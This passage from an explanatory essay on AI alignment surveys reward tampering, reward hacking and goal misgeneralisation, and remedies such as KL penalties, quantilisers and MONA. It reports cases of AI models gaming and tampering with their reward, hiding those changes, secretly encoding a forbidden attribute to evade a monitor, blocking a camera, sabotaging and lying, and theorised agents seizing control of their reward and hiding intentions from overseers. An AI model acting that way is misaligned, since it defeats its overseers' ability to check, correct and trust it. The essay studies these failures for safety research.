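The designs above exist because an ordinary reward maximiser may have a reason to tamper with how it is rewarded. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced one probably would.

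They imagine a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 measuring how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The box removes the problem of misspecification, since by assumption its number is always right. But the agent has to work out what its reward depends on, and at least two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. The reward could be the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera.

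The agent can find out by making the two numbers differ. It will then receive the number the camera sees, which refutes the first hypothesis. From then on, the best way to maximise reward is to control what the camera sees and make sure nobody can ever interfere. People would want to interfere, so the agent would need enough power to stop them.

In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen goes through the six assumptions behind this conclusion:

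1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
5. Its possible actions include some that would give it lasting control over its reward.
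6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in a contest that it is possible to win.

The second and fourth assumptions depend heavily on the agent's time horizon. Suppose the agent earns 0.8 points per step and could earn 1 by controlling the camera. It gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1 percent, and testing it means losing 1 point. Over 10,000 steps, control would add 2,000 points, so a 1 percent chance of it is worth about 20 points, far more than the point lost by testing. Over five steps, the same chance is worth 0.01 points, so the agent wouldn't run the test.

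Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave in the way he fears, and that the third assumption fails for a chess program. The hypothesis "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than one about a computer on planet Earth that evaluates chess games, so a rational program would never test the second. He thinks the bias towards the first hypothesis disappears once an agent's work requires it to understand cameras and computers anyway. Designers could try to restore it through training, and he would like people to investigate whether that works.

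The most important objection is that an agent might learn that reward comes from the camera and not care. This knowledge gives the agent a reason to take control of the signal only if it is trying to get the signal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward is not, in general, what trained agents optimise, though a note he added in 2023 limits the essay to methods such as REINFORCE that change a policy directly. The behaviour of trained policies needs separate discussion. Cohen replies that an agent able to take on unfamiliar tasks has to treat some observation, such as a score or a user saying "perfect", as evidence of what it should be doing. The agent could try to control that observation, whatever it is.

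This reply is somewhat persuasive for an agent that keeps learning its goal from feedback as it works. It is less so for a system that already values what its users want when it starts a new task, and treats their praise as fallible evidence of what they want. Such a system would have no more reason to fake the praise than a doctor has to falsify a patient's test results. But developers would have to produce such a system, and the argument gives reasons why training on reward alone may not produce one.

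Another objection is that an agent might not be able to gain enough power, especially if other capable agents were watching it. Cohen answers that overseers trained in the same way would have the same incentive, so the agent could offer to secure their rewards too. But overseers with short horizons, or with goals that don't depend on a reward signal, might refuse.

The conclusion therefore applies only to agents that meet the conditions, but it is a strong one. In their popular summary in The Decoder, the researchers say that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen and four co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, draw on the argument to propose that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term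 planning agents, and should control the resources needed to build them. They don't think safety tests would be enough, because a capable agent could recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

### Evidence from language models

Language models that write and run code often work close to the programs that score them, so researchers can check whether the models interfere with those programs. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could exploit for reward. The early tasks rewarded flattery, and the later ones rewarded falsifying records of its work. They then gave the model a new task with access to a mock-up of the code that determined its reward.

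The model altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 runs, or about 0.14 percent, although it had never been trained to do so. In seven of those runs it also took steps to hide the change. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 runs. At the first model's rate, we would expect about 137 cases. Retraining the first model not to exploit the early tasks made it tamper less often but didn't stop it entirely.

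The experiment shows that training on milder forms of cheating can lead to tampering, though rarely. It doesn't measure how often tampering arises in ordinary training, because the researchers built tasks to reward dishonesty.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, found much higher rates of cheating without any special training. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), it reported that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, or about 30 percent. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7 percent. METR thought the rates differed probably because the model could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. These counts include exploits that left the scoring process intact, so the rate of tampering alone was lower.

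## When the trained agent pursues something other than its reward

The argument that advanced agents would seize control of their reward assumes that they want reward. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the same rewarded behaviour can serve several goals. For example, the boat trained only where every target lay on the racing line, so it could have learned either to hit targets or to follow the racing line.

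Researchers therefore divide alignment into two problems. *Outer alignment* means that the reward function matches what the designer wants, and reward misspecification is a failure to achieve this. *Inner alignment* means that the goal the trained agent pursues matches the reward function, and goal misgeneralisation is a failure to achieve this. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, point out that reward hacking is visible during training, whereas goal misgeneralisation appears only when circumstances change.

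### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, so they couldn't succeed by memorising a few layouts.

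The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran skilfully to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. This happened with all ten random seeds. The reward function rewarded exactly what the designers wanted, so it wasn't the cause of the failure.

Putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Even agents that had never seen a moved coin during training missed it slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see coins, so they hadn't learned to ignore it completely.

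In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89 percent of the time. We can't say whether this was a mistake, because training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered.

A third environment contained keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, before opening the last chest the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. The reward function correctly gave no reward for keys, but the agent came to pursue them as an end in themselves.

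Different parts of an agent can seem to have different goals. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated values. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor continued through it in all 114 cases. Although the reward was for the coin, the actor seemed to aim at going right and the critic at reaching the wall. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its value estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

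An agent can score badly because it pursues the wrong goal or because it has lost its skill. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues calculate whether a goal explains the agent's path better than fixed rules do. In a small gridworld, they constructed paths that led efficiently to the wrong square and calculated a probability of over 99.9 percent that these were goal-directed. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the probability was about 7 percent. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments, where it is also hard to say how likely each possible goal was to begin with.

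### Failing at an easier game

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents trained on Atari games on easier versions of those games. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Pong, they kept the opponent's paddle still while the ball travelled towards the agent. That paddle normally follows the ball up and down, and earlier work had found that agents use its position to locate the ball.

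About 130 people also took part, each practising one game for 10 to 15 minutes before playing its original and modified versions. They did better on the modified version than on the original in 13 of the 15 games tested. IMPALA, the most adaptable of the standard deep learning agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, and the others lost more.

Blüml and colleagues call these policies misaligned. In Pong, it would be more accurate to say that the agent can no longer locate the ball, since it may still be aiming to return it. They also remark that agents in Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey, tend to prioritise fighting enemies over the rescue, which is closer to having a wrong goal. An agent that loses its skill in a new situation may cause accidents, but one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do much more damage.

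### Searching for the situations that tell goals apart

The 2 percent result in CoinRun suggests that designers could prevent goal misgeneralisation by including enough situations in training where the intended goal and competing goals require different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when such situations are rare.

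In the paper's main example, a mouse earns 1 point for finding cheese in a maze. Suppose the cheese is in the top left corner in all but 1 percent of the training mazes. Ignoring discounting, a policy that always finds the cheese averages 1 point, and a policy that always runs to the corner averages at least 0.99. If training gets only within 0.02 of the best possible average, it could produce either policy. If the cheese is usually elsewhere after deployment, the corner policy will earn almost nothing.

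Their first theorem generalises this. A policy that pursues the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal if the share of training situations that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the shortfall from optimal performance that training tolerates. The theorem shows that training may produce such a policy, but not how likely this is, because that depends on which goals are easier for a network to learn.

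The proposed remedy is to change what training optimises. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy π whose worst regret in any maze θ, measured against the best achievable return V*(θ), is smallest:

minimise over π: max over θ of [ V*(θ) − V(π, θ) ]

In effect, an opponent chooses the maze in which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the policy always goes to the corner, the opponent puts the cheese somewhere else, and the regret is 1. An ideal policy that can see the whole maze has no regret in any maze. So if training brings the policy's worst-case regret within 0.02 of the ideal, its return is within 0.02 of the best possible in every maze, and therefore in any mixture of mazes it encounters later. This is the paper's second theorem.

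In practice, the opponent is a program that keeps and replays the mazes with the highest estimated regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training on the corner task failed unless the cheese was outside the corner in at least about 10 percent of mazes. All the regret-based methods worked at 1 percent. The most advanced version could also edit mazes and had access to the best possible score in each. Agents trained with it generalised well in all three environments at every nonzero share of such mazes they tried, down to one in 100,000.

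When the same method had to estimate the best possible score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training on a version of the keys and chests task. The agent rarely got high scores by chance in the mazes that mattered, so the regret estimates were misleading.

The approach also assumes that designers can train the agent in the situations that reveal what it is pursuing, and that the reward is correct there. But a reward function is most likely to be wrong in rare situations, because the designer probably wasn't thinking about them. A method that makes the agent follow its reward more closely will then also train in the reward's mistakes.

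### Turner's argument

In the experiments so far, agents pursued something that had accompanied reward in training. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we should expect this in general. He defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, and he doubts that training will usually produce one.

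Turner argues from how reward updates a network. In REINFORCE, the return determines how strongly to reinforce each action, but this needn't make the network seek a high return. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the network is processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and move it. If the robot later learns that the button triggers the updates, Turner sees no reason for it to press the button, because nothing has reinforced a tendency to seek it. If the room had blue walls, they would have accompanied every success too, but few people would expect the robot to start caring about them.

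Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for whatever always goes with it. If the goal in training is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people mostly care about other things. He adds that a capable agent that cared about rubbish would have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would change what the agent cared about.

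Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the optimal policy, but only if the agent explores enough. In Turner's example, the greatest reward comes from a drug on the other side of the world. An algorithm that met the theorems' conditions would eventually lead the agent to get the drug. A real agent may never try it, and an agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

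Turner concluded that designers should stop looking for a reward function that is safe to maximise and ask what kind of thinking each reward will reinforce. If he is right, theorems about perfect optimisers of a flawed reward describe agents that training is unlikely to produce. He still expected capable agents to have some weaker desire for reward, and thought that training on many different tasks might strengthen reward-seeking because it is useful in all of them. He had not yet analysed what happens when the agent begins as a pre-trained language model.

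### Why training might select for reward-seeking after all

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment on the essay that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task. Gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters, should then gradually favour reward-seeking.

For example, suppose an automatic grader wrongly rejects 3 percent of good answers and a model can predict which ones. Over 1,000 questions, a model that aims to answer well earns 970 points. A model that aims to satisfy the grader writes what the grader will accept and earns 1,000. The two earn the same only if the grader makes no mistakes that the model can predict.

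Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning reinforcement learning agents, took a position between the two. He thought an agent might come to want task completion, reward or both, depending on what it experienced early in training. If it wanted task completion and understood its situation, it might avoid experiences that would change what it wanted. He preferred to say that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. Lukas Finnveden answered that this is plausible if reward and task completion differ only in a few extreme cases, such as when the agent could seize control of the reward. He found it less plausible if they constantly differ in small ways, because each difference gives a slight advantage to a model that thinks about the grader.

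That description fits training language models from human feedback quite well. A model can nearly always do a little better by considering which answer people will rate most highly. The outcome may therefore depend on how often the reward is wrong in ways the agent can notice, which means outer alignment affects inner alignment.

Recent models provide some evidence of reward-seeking. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that versions of several leading models saved during training reason explicitly about what the grader wants, without special prompting. It treats this reasoning as evidence of reward-seeking but a poor measure of it, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. OpenAI instead measures whether changing a model's beliefs about the grader's preferences changes its behaviour. For example, a model that wrote shorter answers only when it believed the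 grader liked brevity would count as reward-seeking. This measure doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) describes a deliberate attempt to train a model to seek reward. Researchers trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew it could hack. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its reward. But it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or no way to earn a high reward by misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current episode.

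This result counts against the strongest reading of Turner's essay, since training produced a model that did harmful things for reward. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a model, because the researchers chose environments they knew to be hackable. It also gives only limited support to Cohen's fear of a takeover, because that fear depends on a long time horizon and this model seemed to pursue reward one episode at a time.

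Real incidents are harder to interpret. Meek and colleagues attribute the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, largely to misconfigured environments that OpenAI's agents hacked for more reward. METR, which investigated the attack, thought the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how their scorer worked. An agent could want that because it valued a high score, or because it had learned that studying the scorer helped it finish tasks.

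Byrnes later became more pessimistic about what training selects for. *Reward Function Design* (2025) considers rewards that depend only on visible behaviour and the state of the world, as nearly all current ones do. Under such a reward, a penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught lying. If an agent sometimes gains by lying undetected, training will reinforce undetected lying, and Byrnes expects the habit to extend eventually to much worse deceptions. His argument is about future systems that learn somewhat as brains do, and it applies to language models only if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning. A reward could avoid the problem by also depending on what the agent is thinking. Byrnes believes human social instincts work this way, but nobody knows how to write such a reward for a machine.

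### When cheating spreads

Training on a flawed reward can also give a model motives that have little to do with the reward. Anthropic reported this in November 2025 in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pre-trained model hints about manipulating its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. Models that learned to cheat also began to deceive people and sabotage work, although they were rewarded for passing programming tasks.

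Strictly forbidding the model to cheat during training made sabotage and lying more likely, according to the headline of The Decoder's article. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, was effective. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* reports that this could stop the misbehaviour from spreading to other areas without requiring the model to stop cheating.

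That essay suggests that the model infers what sort of character it is supposed to be. If training rewards cheating that the instructions forbid, it rewards acting like someone who breaks rules when it benefits them, and such a person might well lie and sabotage too. Rewarding the same action when the instructions permit it reinforces acting like someone who does what they are told. This would explain why the same reward can have such different effects, and it fits Turner's view that we should look at what a reward reinforces.

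Taylor and colleagues (2025), whose work is described in the role inference essay, found a similar effect when they fine-tuned models on examples of cheating at harmless tasks such as writing poetry. The models went on to fantasise about establishing dictatorships and to encourage people to do harmful things. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose clearly as models began to hack their rewards, with no such rise in training runs where models never learned to hack. Models trained with inoculation prompts scored very close to models that never learned to hack.

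*Shallow Beliefs* also tested whether a general belief could replace the instructions. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents until it held that reward hacking was compatible with being aligned. The model maintained this under direct questioning, adversarial prompting and debate, and judged its own hacks more favourably. But the belief didn't inoculate the model against wider misalignment, so a model's stated view of reward hacking is a poor guide to how learning to hack will affect it.

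Inoculation may also hide the misbehaviour rather than remove it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can leave misbehaviour that appears only in particular contexts. For instance, a model might learn to behave badly only when a prompt resembles the ones used in training. It would then score well on tests with ordinary prompts but misbehave for a user whose prompt happened to contain the trigger. The model trained on 80 hackable environments looked aligned when there was no sign of a grader, so testing it only in that setting could have been misleading.

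### The dispute over the "Era of Experience"

Language models start with many human habits from their training text. Future agents might have far fewer. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", a book chapter released in 2025, the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience.

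Silver and Sutton propose basing rewards on measurable signals from the world, such as health data, exam results, profits or energy use. A neural network would choose and combine the signals to suit the user. If someone asked to get fitter, the reward might depend on their heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The network would also adjust the reward based on how satisfied users said they were. In a podcast interview, Silver said that a system that responded to human distress would change course long before it covered the world in paperclips. He also said he didn't claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe would need an enormous amount of research.

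Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably be of this kind, but argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the plan fails on both outer and inner alignment. An agent rewarded for steps could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise under threat of death. If the reward also depends on satisfaction, the agent could force or manipulate people into reporting it. Adjusting the mixture of signals doesn't help if every available mixture gives a high reward to some disastrous behaviour.

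Byrnes points out an inner alignment problem with agents of this type, which judge their plans by a learned value function. Training makes this function approximate the reward, but the two can differ for a plan unlike any the agent has tried. Normally the reward corrects the estimate afterwards, but the correction comes too late if the agent's plan was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its reward function.

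Byrnes expects developers' current practice of patching rewards and environments to keep working for some time and to produce impressive products. The practice would fail once an agent could plan around its developers' interventions, for example by hiding its intentions until nobody could stop it.

He doesn't think we can infer much about such agents from the decent behaviour of current chatbots. Language models pick up some human kindness from the text they learn to imitate. An agent that learns by trial and error could observe kindness and predict it accurately without being inclined to be kind. It would cooperate when that served its goal. He thinks a suitable reward and training environment probably exist, but that nobody has found them yet.

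Sutton has asked in a talk whether people are projecting threats onto machines that don't exist yet. Byrnes replies that Sutton already predicts future agents' abilities from their algorithms, and that we can use the same method to learn something about their motives. That is fair, but Byrnes's own prediction that such agents would almost certainly be callous is much more confident than the evidence allows. His examples show convincingly that simple combinations of measurements would be unsafe for a very capable agent to maximise. He supports his broader claim, that every possible reward in Silver and Sutton's scheme is flawed, by offering to find the flaw in any that someone writes down. An agent might also learn from a mixture of human text and experience, in which case it would start with some human habits. But the narrower claim that the problem is unsolved seems right, and Silver comes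 close to conceding it in his own comments.

### Is a good reward function even necessary?

In CoinRun, the reward was right but the agent pursued something else, so a good reward function isn't sufficient to produce the desired goal. It isn't necessary either, because an agent can learn the desired goal from a wrong reward. Suppose the designers had wanted the agent to reach the end of the level but had carelessly rewarded it for getting the coin. Because the coin was always at the end during training, they would have ended up with the same agent, which runs to the end of the level, as they wanted, wherever the coin is.

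An agent can learn a desirable goal from a flawed reward, and people may be an example. Byrnes notes that many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, even though the brain's reward system would score the drugs highly. If we think of the brain as a reinforcement learner, this is a failure of inner alignment that most of us are glad of. Inoculation prompting is a more practical example: training still rewards cheating, but the model behaves much better elsewhere.

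The lucky CoinRun agent would learn from the reward to go for the coin if its designers trained it further on levels with the coin in other places. Minimax regret training would teach it this faster, because it prioritises such levels. Byrnes describes a more general dilemma. If training fits an agent's motives too closely to the reward, the agent will exploit the reward's errors. Stopping earlier gives good motives a better chance of surviving, but then the agent's goals depend on accidents of its training and on how it extends familiar ideas to new cases. He thinks that halting the updates after a fixed time would be too crude.

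Two failures could in principle cancel out, as they do in the invented version of CoinRun. Byrnes considers this unlikely for the agents Silver and Sutton describe, and designers who relied on it would need better evidence than good behaviour in training that the failures had cancelled out. A good reward function is therefore not strictly necessary, but it makes further training much less dangerous, because pressure to follow the reward more closely then moves the agent towards the intended goal.

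The argument for desirable goals therefore needs a small correction. Its third premise was that when return and people's wishes differ, a more capable agent uses its extra capability to increase return. An agent like the one in CoinRun instead uses it to pursue whatever goal it has learned, so a faster runner would pass the coin sooner. Everitt and Hutter's inequality already covers this case, because U can be any utility the agent optimises, including one that nobody wrote down. Its guarantee then depends on how well the learned goal matches what people want, which is much harder to check than the wording of a reward function.

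## Seeking benefit by limiting optimisation instead

Goldilocks' Law suggests that designers could accept some flaws in a reward and limit how hard the agent optimises it. Each design below limits optimisation in a different way. If one of them made agents robustly beneficial whatever their reward, robust benefit would not require a desirable goal.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

One such limit is the penalty that language model developers use to discourage drift from the original model. If π₀ is the trusted starting policy, they look for the policy π that maximises

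E[proxy reward] − w × D(π ‖ π₀)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, we take the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, then average over the answers the new policy gives. The weight w sets how much proxy reward the policy must gain to justify a given departure.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan examine when a penalty of this kind works. They start from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the designers' real goal under the behaviour they have in mind. In a traffic simulator, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys when cars drive roughly as humans do. But when the researchers trained a few self-driving cars on average speed alone, the cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars behind them on the ramps stood still.

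Let r be the correlation between proxy and intended reward under the trusted policy. If r is above zero, and the new policy does nothing that the trusted policy never does, then

gain in intended reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations under the trusted policy. Another measure of departure from that policy, χ² (chi-squared), averages how many times as often each piece of behaviour now occurs, without taking logarithms, and subtracts 1.

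We can apply the bound to the earlier coding agent, with its ordinary, careful and rigged fixes. At an optimisation pressure of 1, χ² is about 0.4. The bound guarantees that the intended reward rises by at least 0.07 points, and it actually rises by 0.08. At a pressure of 2, rigged fixes are about 1,500 times as common as before training, and χ² is about 238. The bound allows a loss of up to 1.5 points, and the actual loss is 1.4. KL divergence only rises from 0.09 to 1.3, so a χ² penalty increases much more than a KL penalty when behaviour that used to be very rare becomes more common.

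*Correlated Proxies* also recommends comparing the situations that policies lead to, as well as their actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at each step takes nearly the same actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that answers once, but can differ greatly for an agent that takes many steps.

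The researchers trained agents on flawed proxies with each kind of penalty. The table shows median intended reward, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose values are in thousands.

| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
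| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Every penalty prevented a disaster, but the gain over the trusted policy varied a lot. In the pandemic task, the penalised agents achieved only a small part of the improvement possible with a correct reward. The results also somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because they use the penalty weight that performed best for each method on the intended reward. A designer who could measure the intended reward that well would have little need for the proxy. The theory gives a formula for the weight, but it depends on r, which the designer can only estimate.

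*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes both this kind of penalty and stopping training early as ways to limit how much an agent learns about its environment. Limiting this learning reduces both the risk and the potential value. The bound also measures improvement over the trusted policy, so if that policy regularly harms people, an agent that improves on it slightly may still harm people regularly.

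### When errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The result depends on whether the error is *light-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls at least exponentially with their size, or *heavy-tailed*, meaning that it falls more slowly than any exponential.

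Suppose the trusted policy's proxy reward has a heavy tail, so that it gives an answer with a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy gives such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. These answers alone contribute at least 10 points to its average reward. With t at 1,000, it gives them 1 percent of the time, and its KL divergence from the trusted policy is about 0.15. With t at a million, it gives them once in 100,000 answers, and the divergence is about 0.0003. Raising t therefore shrinks the KL penalty towards zero, while these answers still contribute at least 10 points. If the extreme rewards are all error, the new policy's users get almost exactly what the trusted policy would have given them.

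With a light tail of e^(−t), the same trick would require a divergence of about 10 at either threshold. A χ² penalty would be large even for the policy in the heavy-tailed example, where χ² is about 100t, but it would fail for heavier tails such as 1/t^1.5.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. This can fail if V and X are not independent. Suppose the quality of answers follows a bell curve, and proxy scores are exact for very good and very bad answers but have large random errors for average ones. The errors are light-tailed and have a mean of zero, but nearly all the answers with the highest proxy scores are average ones with inflated scores.

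To see which case applies in practice, the researchers tested two open reward models. The scores for 16,000 passages written by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light tails. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best string 1 percent of the time would gain only about 0.03 points of reward, with a KL divergence of more than 13. Neither test is conclusive, because nobody can search every possible string.

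Light tails alone don't rule out the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in over-optimised language models. Kwa and colleagues think the decline probably happened because errors and utility aren't independent, and they conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why training from human feedback has worked. Designers can remove heavy tails by capping the reward, but a cap can introduce new errors. For example, a share-trading agent with capped rewards may get the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

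### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor designed the *quantiliser* for goals that leave out something important. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a notice from the research institute where she worked, gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

A quantiliser ranks the actions of a trusted policy by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from these with the same relative probabilities as the trusted policy. With q = 1, it imitates the trusted policy. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximiser of the proxy, but it never takes an action that the trusted policy would never take.

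The guarantee follows in two steps. Let D(a) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser does. Keeping a fraction q of the probability and scaling it up to 1 multiplies each surviving probability by 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. The quantiliser's expected harm is the sum of Q(a)h(a) over all actions. This is at most the sum of D(a)h(a)/q, so

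expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (expected harm of the trusted policy)/q

Suppose human traders have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a crash, and a crash counts as a harm of 1. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. It reaches this limit only if every action that causes a crash is in the top 1 percent by expected profit. With q = 0.001, the limit is 1, which is the harm of a certain crash, so it guarantees no safety.

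The proof uses only q and the trusted policy's record, so nobody has to list the possible harms or know how wrong the proxy is. In the coding example, 9.99 percent of the original fixes are careful and 0.01 percent are rigged. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 would choose a careful fix 99.9 percent of the time and earn an average intended reward of about 1.99, close to the maximum of 2. Reweighting by e^(β × reward) never raised that average above about 1.18 for any β. The quantiliser does better because it uses only the order of the rewards, so the large proxy reward for rigged fixes doesn't make them any more likely to be chosen within the top tenth.

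*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when this approach is the best choice. If the proxy can overrate actions without limit but can underrate them only by a fixed amount, some quantiliser offers the best worst-case guarantee. If the reverse is true, plain imitation or plain optimisation gives the better guarantee. If errors can be unlimited in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee. The trusted policy might then cause great harms that are acceptable only because great benefits offset them, and selecting by proxy reward could keep the harms and lose the benefits.

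Carey also trained quantilisers on human play in three simulated tasks. In one, a pinball game, players can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer was assumed not to want. The quantilisers did better by the intended standard than ordinary reinforcement learning on all three tasks. But they did clearly better than plain imitation on only one task, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two, including the pinball game, which was the only task where a theoretical guarantee applied. This may be partly because a trained network only approximates a quantiliser, and has fewer examples to learn from when it copies only the best ones.

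Optimisation is harder to limit in tasks with many steps. If an agent quantilises each action separately with q = 0.9, a particular sequence of 100 actions can become more than 37,000 times as likely as under the trusted policy. Designers can avoid this by ranking whole plans, but then they need a way to sample and compare them. How to train a quantiliser is an open problem, according to a reply to readers in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

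### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A trusted policy limits how unusual an agent's behaviour can become. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit how far ahead training can make the agent plan. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of using the whole return, MONA trains each action only on

immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. This amounts to setting γ to 0 and relying on the overseer's foresight. The overseer may use a reward model, a panel of people or a long investigation, but must not use what happened after the action.

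A coding agent might first write tests and then write code to pass them. Suppose that correct tests earn 1 point whether they are easy or thorough, and that the code then earns 1 point with easy tests but averages 0.6 with thorough ones. Ordinary training favours easy tests, by 2 points to 1.6. Under MONA, the points for code don't affect how the agent writes tests, so if the overseer gives 0.5 points of approval for thoroughness, the agent will write thorough tests.

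Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control states or rewards after the present step, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent therefore gains nothing from a *multi-step* reward hack, in which an early action sets up a later reward. The overseer only needs to see no reason to approve of the early action, and can do so without recognising the hack.

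The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, two of which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash:

- **Writing tests, then code.** The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests that made its code easy to pass. It earned a high reward in training but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent earned less in training and did much better on the separate tests. Both results held over ten random seeds.
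- **Reviewing loans.** The model rewrote an application and then decided on it. Nationality helped to predict how the loan would perform, but a monitor watched the rewritten text for any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality secretly, and MONA didn't.
- **Moving blocks.** An agent in a small gridworld was supposed to deliver one block. With ordinary training it learned to block the camera that watched it and then deliver two. With MONA it delivered one.

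In further tests, better foresight from the overseer led to better policies, though even noisy foresight could work well. When the approval depended on actual outcomes, multi-step hacking could return. The environments were deliberately simple, and the language model tasks had only two steps, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how much it would help a real product.

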